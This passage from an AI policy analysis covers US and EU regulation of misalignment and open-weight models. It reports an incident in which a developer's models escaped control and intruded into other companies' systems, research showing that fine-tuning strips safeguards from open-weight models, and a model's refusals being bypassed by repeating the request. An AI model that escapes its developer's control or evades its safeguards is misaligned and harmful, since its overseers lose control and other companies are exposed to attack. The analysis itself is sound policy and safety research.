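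The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced the same day, would require the largest companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20m a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The intrusion that brought the bill attention began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written would probably not have covered it.

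By September the proposals were stricter. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter published by ARI (2026) and asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

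On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. In the House, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House.

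In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists.

Anthropic circulated a narrower draft in October. It would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. Export controls had cut off two of Anthropic's own models four months earlier, so the company had an obvious interest in that clause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the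 FRONTIER Act. Developers may accept a costly power such as suspension when a law makes it hard to use.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. Voters may have been thinking more about data centres than about misalignment, so the poll shows that AI has become important in elections, but not that voters want any particular safety rule.

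The new majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". But some Republicans support safety legislation, and a new AI safety caucus in the House has leaders from both parties.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan published on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead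 without Obernolte.

Some members want to act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lieu, the Democrat behind the shutdown bill, hopes to pass it by then. House Republicans hope to pass their own summer legislation, which would fund a federal AI standards centre with $100m a year, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Level of obligation |
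|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, with some process duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, with some process duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Disclosure; process and audit for any compulsory audits |
| EU AI Act, with the code's safety chapter | In force | Process and audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending and under revision | Process and audit, with emergency prohibition |
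| Senate draft | Stalled | Process duties, with power to prohibit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | Performance standard for shutdown, with emergency prohibition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pending | Prohibition |

### Neglect or regulation without a standard

The EU has binding duties that address misalignment, so lawmakers have not neglected the risk entirely. California's law is weaker evidence against neglect because it relies on disclosure. Neglect is more plausible at the US federal level. Five months after a developer lost control of its models and they broke into other companies' systems, Congress had not changed developers' legal obligations. Five months is too short to prove a lasting gap, and the incident did make proposals stricter. But attention fades after an accident, and some senators had expected a bill within weeks.

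Elsewhere, misalignment is better described as regulated by disclosure and audit than as neglected. Legislators have required developers to assess misalignment, explain their plans and report accidents, because these duties don't depend on an agreed measure of alignment. The lack of such a measure also explains why most of the American bills combine process duties with an emergency power to stop a model, but don't set a required level of safety.

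The lack of a measure of alignment doesn't fully excuse regulators, because they could set standards for some of the safeguards around a model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An inspector could test compliance with these limits by staging incidents, much as NIST plans to test DNA screening software. A legal limit on response time would be a measurable duty, though it would not make a model aligned, and monitoring at OpenAI's level would be expensive. OpenAI adopted its current limits only after the July intrusion, when no law required them.

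## Misuse of open-weight models

OpenAI could pause its models after the incidents of 2026 because it ran them on its own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't pause the copies that other people hold. Researchers have found a cheap way to keep some dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, but none of the safeguards they tested withstood a combination of attacks. The EU nevertheless imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable open-weight models. The US government has so far not restricted open-weight models, and many American politicians want to promote them.

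### Why safeguards stop at the download

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can check each request and response, keep a record, and close a customer's account. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse depend on this arrangement. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the provider can't see the requests or block the responses.

Open-weight models have some protection built in, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid existing safeguards. It quotes earlier research which found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them in place.

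Developers can't recall an open-weight model once they have released it. They can publish a safer version, but that helps less than a security update for ordinary software does. People install security updates because the flaw endangers them, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the older version.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned something dangerous has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by removing material related to biological weapons from a body of text and training language models from scratch on the rest.

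The filter has two stages. A program first approves any document with fewer than two words from a list of suspicious terms, which clears more than 90% of the text. A small AI classifier then screens the remaining documents for removal. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as the training. If that share held for a training run with a $100m computing bill, the filter would cost about $830,000.

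The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted this training far better than models with other safeguards did. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened the main rival method, but it didn't affect the filtered models. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' ability in unrelated subjects.

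These results are encouraging, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. A $10,000 attack might succeed. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the science that remains.

The test questions are another limitation. They cover harmless facts that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and in the original set, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed many questions that other models could answer without reading them. Even so, a score on factual questions doesn't establish how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

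Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the information could read it without the model's help.

Filtering is harder to apply to cyberattacks. A virology paper is fairly easy to separate from a novel or a tax guide, but the skills for breaking into a program overlap heavily with those for repairing it. A filter that removed the skills for breaking in would probably also damage the skills for repair, and programming is one of the main uses of these models. The lost value would then be much larger than the filter's computing bill.

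### Training a model to resist tampering

Another group of methods leaves the knowledge in the training data and changes the model afterwards. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that its internal calculations go wrong when it handles a dangerous subject. More elaborate versions simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to stay safe under them. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method of this kind out of their tests because it was delicate and needed a lot of computing power. Earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against further training and made models less fluent.

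Circuit breaking works well alongside filtering because it interferes with dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering can't do, while filtering is more resistant to further training. The two together performed best when O'Brien and colleagues tried each attack separately, but every defence failed when they combined further training with information in the prompt. They also taught models false information about biological threats, which often increased the models' scores on the test questions.

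Claims about tamper resistance are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against deliberate retraining before release. According to the same paper, an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

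Therefore, none of these safeguards is mature. Several frontier developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. A regulator could require filtering, since it is cheap and developers know how to do it, but could not yet require a proven level of resistance.

### How far open models trail closed ones

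Safeguards on open-weight models matter more when those models are close behind the best closed ones, because defenders have less time to prepare for each new ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured this gap for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

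AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model had to break into without help. The best-known network has about 20 computers and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares two Chinese open-weight models with Anthropic's closed models on the short tasks and on this network.

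| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack active defenders, so success in them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal.

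The gap may have widened since. AISI says two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and it doesn't predict whether open models will match them as quickly. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but much worse than the leading American models. K3's safeguards didn't block the attempts. A wide margin in scores doesn't convert directly into months of lag, so this result doesn't contradict the July estimate.

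Defenders who have early access to a closed model can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Legislators work more slowly. The EU allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of its labelling duties, more than three times as long as a seven-month lag between closed and open models.

### Who would lose from a ban on release

Withholding the weights is the only dependable measure against misuse, and the loss falls largely on people who would have used them for ordinary purposes. AISI's own researchers use open weights for some of their safety work. The table draws on AISI's list of benefits and on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models. The substitutes in the table are suggestions for comparison.

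| Who would lose | What open weights give them | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with confidential data | A model that runs on their own machines and sends no data to a provider | A provider's promise of confidentiality |
| Start-ups and universities | An advanced model for the price of the computing | A hosted model, often at a higher price |
| Safety researchers | Access to a model's internal calculations | Special access that a developer can refuse |
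| Businesses that build on a model | A version that no provider can change or withdraw | A long-term contract |

Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 cost about 60% less than Claude Opus 4.6. These were cyber tasks, so attackers would save as much as other users.

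Open models also have many users. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Vercel figures showing that open-weight models processed 54% of tokens on the American company's AI Gateway on 25 August 2026. One platform's customers don't represent the whole market, but the figure suggests that a ban would affect many users. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, says losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

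A ban on new releases wouldn't take away the models that people already have, so its cost would start small and grow as the best permitted open model fell further behind. A ban limited to models that failed a test for dangerous abilities would cost less, because most open-weight models would pass. Nobody has produced a reliable monetary estimate of either ban's cost.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. If a developer publishes the weights under a free and open licence, it doesn't have to write the technical documentation that the Act requires of other general-purpose models. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

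The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models have the same "process and audit" duties as developers of closed models. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would achieve little after thousands of people had downloaded it, so the EU's best opportunity to reduce the risk comes before release. The Act also bans some uses, such as systems that generate intimate imagery of people without their consent.

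American policy has favoured releasing open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, particularly those that open weights add beyond closed models and other existing technology, and prepare to act if they grew. California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, so a developer above its thresholds has to publish a safety report before releasing a model, whether open or closed.

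In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would let the government test their most advanced models before release. On 4 August the White House told American companies that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says American open-weight models were also exempt, though officials might review them later if their abilities increased sharply.

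The exemption is less important than it sounds, because the tests were voluntary. The government also doesn't need a developer's permission to test weights that anyone can download, as CAISI's work on Kimi K3 shows. But testing a model after its release is too late to prevent misuse. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open models in the programme and calls on Congress to make it permanent and mandatory.

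Representative Gabe Evans introduced a bill to help open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, on 27 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it under the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and a subcommittee passed it on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to promote American open models and publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", including their safeguards against misuse and any help they give with biological or chemical weapons.

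| Measure | Level of obligation for developers of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary open-source models | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Process and audit |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, with some process duties |
| US testing programme of August 2026 | None |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (pending) | None |

Global Times calls the Evans bill a double standard because it promotes American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. Global Times is an interested party, but its criticism identifies a real weakness. The bill's risk assessments would cover only foreign models, even though a dangerous ability is no safer when an American company releases it. GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also wants incentives for American companies to release weights.

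### Arguments for and against restrictions

The industry letter of 24 July acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against a ban, on the grounds that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that open weights let many outside teams look for weaknesses. It adds that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure.

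Openness does help defenders, but the letter's comparison with open-source software goes too far. Programmers can read a program's code to find and fix bugs, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Even if a model is corrected, people who prefer the old version can keep using it. The argument about defenders is also weaker for a newly dangerous model than for models everyone already has, because the developer could give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, before deciding whether to publish anything.

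More than 200 organisations had signed the letter by August. Many would profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them, and cloud companies that rent out computing power. Google and OpenAI signed, although Axios had grouped OpenAI with the opponents of open models two days before the letter's date. Anthropic did not sign.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. He has also suggested that Chinese models break American rules. Compulsory reviews are more targeted than a ban on open weights, because a model that passed could still be released. But Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if a review blocked a free competitor, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

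Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, opposes regulation for a different reason. He says it would harm the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished writing it. Obsolescence is a fair objection to a rule that names a particular model or technique. It is less convincing against a duty to test each new model before release, because the tests can change without a new rule.

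### Export controls and free speech

American export law gives the government more power over hosted models than over published ones. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) explains that the June controls on two of Anthropic's models applied only to foreign users, but the company disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. A developer can't disable a model for everyone once its weights are public.

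US export rules also generally don't apply to published technology and software. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, exempted open ones. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* notes that it had never been enforced.

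Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule controls computing power, which a developer needs before it has any weights to release. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could previously use restricted American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives such companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

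That limit would slow a developer but not stop it. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 of these chips would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company might also divide its work among unconnected data centres or use Chinese chips. The rule aims to protect national security in general, so it would affect closed Chinese models as much as open ones.

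Free-speech law might limit a direct ban in the United States. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a dispute over encryption software that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Unlike source code, model weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, insisting on a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A release licence with similar protections would have a better chance in court than a general ban.

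### Releases from other countries

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come from China, so an American ban on releasing weights wouldn't apply to their developers. Americans could still download the models unless a second law prohibited it. Companies and universities would probably obey that law, but criminals could get the models from a foreign website. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models in the United States would give other countries the lead in them.

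A national rule costs more per dollar of harm avoided when foreign developers release equally capable models. Suppose misuse of a model would cause $100m of harm a month, and banning its release would cost the country's AI industry $1bn in business it never recovers. If no foreign developer releases an equally capable model for 20 months, the ban avoids $2bn of harm, at a cost of $0.50 per dollar avoided. If one does so after five months, the ban avoids only $500m and costs $2 per dollar. Strict climate rules can cause a similar problem, called carbon leakage, when production and its emissions move abroad. A government can respond by charging a levy on imported steel at the border, but it can't easily charge one on a downloaded file.

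The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that foreign developers would release their models whatever the United States did. Chinese companies could decide to keep their most capable models closed for commercial reasons, or their government could require it after an attack on Chinese targets. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which could eventually produce a common limit on what developers release. A delay of a few months can also help if defenders use it to repair software.

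A country that can't keep a model out can still make it harder to misuse. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would work the same way whether a buyer got advice from an American model or a Chinese one, and patched software resists attacks made with either. Neither measure requires foreign developers to cooperate or anyone to give up the benefits of open weights.

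## Testing the prediction against the laws and against rival explanations

The cost of reducing each of the four risks doesn't predict how strictly the law treats it. In December 2026 the EU had stricter duties for developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, than for companies that generate synthetic content, and it had no general screening duty for DNA suppliers. Cost better explains why particular bills passed or failed. But visible victims, industry support and existing legal powers explain many of the same decisions, and four risks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

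### Obligations in the EU and at US federal level

| Risk | Cost of reducing it | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive synthetic content | Low | Disclosure, with some process duties | None |
| Misuse by anonymous customers (DNA orders) | Low to moderate | None yet, but a screening law is pending | Process and audit, for buyers with federal funding |
| Misalignment of frontier models | High | Process and audit | Voluntary |
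| Misuse of open-weight models | High | Process and audit for models with systemic risk, disclosure for others | None |

If risks that cost more to reduce carried weaker obligations, the top two rows would have the stricter rules. In the EU, the order is nearly reversed. California's rules on labelling and on frontier models are both mainly disclosure rules, and the frontier law took effect first. US federal policy fits the prediction a little better, because its only binding rule covers a risk that is fairly cheap to counter. But labelling is cheaper still, and no federal law requires it.

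The EU and the United States also differ more than cost can explain. Testing a model for misalignment costs a developer about the same whichever of them requires it. Clean marine fuel also cost about the same under either regulator, but the EU and the International Maritime Organization treated it very differently.

A defender of the cost explanation could reply that legislators care about the cost of the duty, not the cost of removing the risk. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is aligned, but a developer can assess the risk, write a report and hire an evaluator for a small part of what it spends on training. On this view, the EU chose an affordable duty for a risk that is expensive to remove. This reply is plausible, but it makes the explanation much harder to refute, because legislators can find an affordable duty for almost any risk.

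### Misalignment in 684 federal documents

A broader test is to count how often American lawmakers and officials write about each risk. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed 684 federal documents from the archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each document's last major activity, such as its proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

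Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, scored each document on 24 risks. A document got the middle score if it mentioned a risk only briefly. It got the top score if it set out concrete measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. The table shows a selection.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with concrete measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
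| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |

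Toxic content and AI pursuing its own goals are easy to compare because each comes up in 38 documents. Companies already reduce toxic content with filters and moderators, but there is no dependable way to stop AI from pursuing its own goals. The difference of 18 percentage points between the two risks is therefore in the direction that the cost explanation predicts.

The difference is weak evidence, however. A standard test of two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.7, so if the true shares were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a share 3 points higher for misalignment to a share 40 points higher for toxic content. The calculation also treats the two groups as independent, although some documents may mention both risks. Researchers would need about 100 documents on each risk to have an 80% chance of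 detecting a real difference of this size.

A few coding errors could also change the result. If the language model overstated the coverage of three of the 17 toxic-content documents, the z-score falls to about 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the coding project, warns that the model tends to overstate the coverage of documents that contain governance language. The team chose the model after comparing it with human reviewers on only six documents and has not finished a systematic validation.

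Environmental harm, which also comes up in 38 documents, is evidence against the cost explanation. Only two of those documents set out concrete measures, even though clean power is often cheap and officials can measure a data centre's electricity use. The difference from misalignment has a z-score of about 2.5, so the evidence against the cost explanation is statistically stronger than the evidence for it. Neither result is strong evidence, because 24 risks make 276 possible pairs, and someone looking for a striking pair will probably find one. The archive also leaves out most general laws, such as pollution rules that apply to data centres without mentioning AI.

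Poor robustness, which means that a system fails to work reliably when conditions change, doesn't fit the cost explanation well. Almost seven times as many documents mention it as mention misalignment, but the share of those documents that set out concrete measures is nearly the same for both problems. If ordinary testing makes robustness cheap to improve, more of the documents that mention it should set out measures. If robustness is expensive to improve, officials have been surprisingly willing to raise a problem they can't easily solve. Transparency doesn't fit well either, because researchers still can't explain most of a large model's decisions, yet 44% of the documents that mention the problem set out measures. Some of those measures may only require companies to disclose information, which they can do without understanding the model.

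Risks from interactions between AI systems fit the cost explanation, since they are new and technically difficult, but one additional detailed document would raise their share from 11% to 22%. The weapons figure is uncertain because Hung and colleagues' appendix pairs the label for weapons with the description of fraud, and vice versa. If the counts follow the descriptions, the weapons figure is 62 of 160 documents, or 39%. Either weapons figure is above the share for misalignment.

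Even with perfect coding, this wouldn't be a direct test of the four risks. The categories describe harms, so none of them corresponds to labelling, identity checks or open weights. The same weapons category could cover both an anonymous customer and someone with a downloaded model. The documents also include bills that never passed, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. The count ends six months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so it leaves out the stricter bills that followed.

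### How severe experts think the risks are

Legislators might simply respond to the size of a risk. The best available comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on the same 24 risks, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

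Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100bn in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the experts' average estimates beside the number of federal documents.

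| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards | Documents that mention it | Documents with concrete measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
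| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 91 | 25 |

The 7% figure for false information may be unreliable because it comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, which misreports at least one other result of the survey.

The severity of a risk is a poor predictor of how much official attention it gets. The experts considered misalignment more likely to be catastrophic than false information, but fewer than half as many documents mention misalignment. They considered centralisation of power more likely to be catastrophic than either, but only one document set out concrete measures against it. Cost or some other factor could therefore matter, but we can't tell which, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how expensive or difficult each risk would be to reduce.

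In their second scenario, with "cost-effective" safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by almost half for both misalignment and false information. If the experts had believed that misalignment has no affordable countermeasure, its reduction should have been much smaller. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the reductions as a measure of tractability, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall and each expert could imagine a different set of safeguards. Several participants also doubted that pragmatic measures would do much about misalignment. Even so, the average answer indirectly suggests that a substantial part of the misalignment risk is affordable to reduce, as is the case with cement.

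The experts' numbers are not reliable forecasts, because the experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people who specialise in a danger may overestimate it. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception by misaligned systems, so the count of 38 documents on AI pursuing its own goals probably understates official attention to misalignment.

### The 2023 executive order

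Comparing decisions that one authority made at the same time removes some of these problems, because the political climate is the same for all of them. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered all four risks and treated each differently.

| Subject | What the order set in motion | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Developers had to report training plans and safety tests to the government | Defense Production Act |
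| Foreign cloud customers | The Commerce Department had to propose binding rules on identity checks and reporting | Emergency powers over foreign transactions |
| Gene synthesis | Research agencies had to make screening a condition of funding | Control of federal grants |
| Labelling | Officials had to study techniques and write guidance, including for the government's own content | No comparable power over private AI companies |
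| Open weights | The Commerce Department had to consult the public and report to the president | None needed |

The order put no labelling duty on private companies, though labelling would have had one of the strictest rules if cost had determined how strict the rules were. It did require developers of the largest models to hand over information. Its definition of those models included ones that could evade human control through deception, so the order imposed a binding disclosure duty for a risk that is expensive to reduce.

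The last column of the table explains the pattern better. A president can demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, and can attach conditions to grants. No existing law let him order every AI company to label its output. Missing standards were also part of the problem. The order directed officials to identify existing labelling methods and any further standards that might be needed.

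The treatment of open weights fits the cost explanation better. The order stated that publishing weights could bring large benefits to innovation as well as large security risks, and losing those benefits is close to the idea of value forgone. Officials therefore asked for a study before deciding anything. But the president also lacked an obvious legal power to stop publication, so the cost explanation and the legal one both predict caution.

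President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting duty for frontier models ended, while the funding condition for DNA survived in a stricter form, as the cost explanation would predict. But the new administration also opposed regulating AI developers in general, so cost may not be why the reporting duty ended.

### SB 942, SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

Governor Gavin Newsom made two decisions in September 2024 that seem to fit the cost explanation closely. On 19 September he signed California's labelling law, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942). Ten days later he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100m to train.

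Cost was only part of Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered the largest models even when they were used for something harmless, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried about discouraging innovation and wanted rules better grounded in evidence. A governor under pressure from a local industry has reasons to avoid saying that a bill would cost the industry too much, so the message doesn't settle how much cost mattered.

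The two bills differed in other ways. Newsom's office announced SB 942 together with two bills on sexually explicit deepfakes, which had identifiable victims. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while SB 942 drew much less debate. Low cost also wasn't enough to pass every labelling bill. AB 3211, a more demanding proposal on watermarks, failed to become law that year even though OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported it.

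SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models. This form of customer verification was fairly cheap, but the veto blocked it along with everything else. In a count of laws, it would appear as a cheap countermeasure that failed, though it may have failed because of the rest of the bill.

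A better comparison is between SB 1047 and SB 53, the frontier law that the same governor signed in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty to take reasonable care against severe harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Identity checks on large computing customers | Yes | No |
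| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training | $1m |

For a model with $100m in computing costs, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10m, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 passed with a lighter burden on developers, while the risk, the state and the governor stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence for the cost explanation, but it concerns the cost of the law to developers, since the cost of making a model safe had not obviously fallen.

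In the year between the two decisions, however, an expert group that Newsom had convened recommended more transparency from frontier developers, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic may have endorsed the bill because of its lower burden. If so, cost affects legislation partly through industry support, and treating that support as a separate explanation would underestimate the effect of cost.

### The EU's delays of 2026

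In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed several duties. William Fry gives the new dates, which differ widely.

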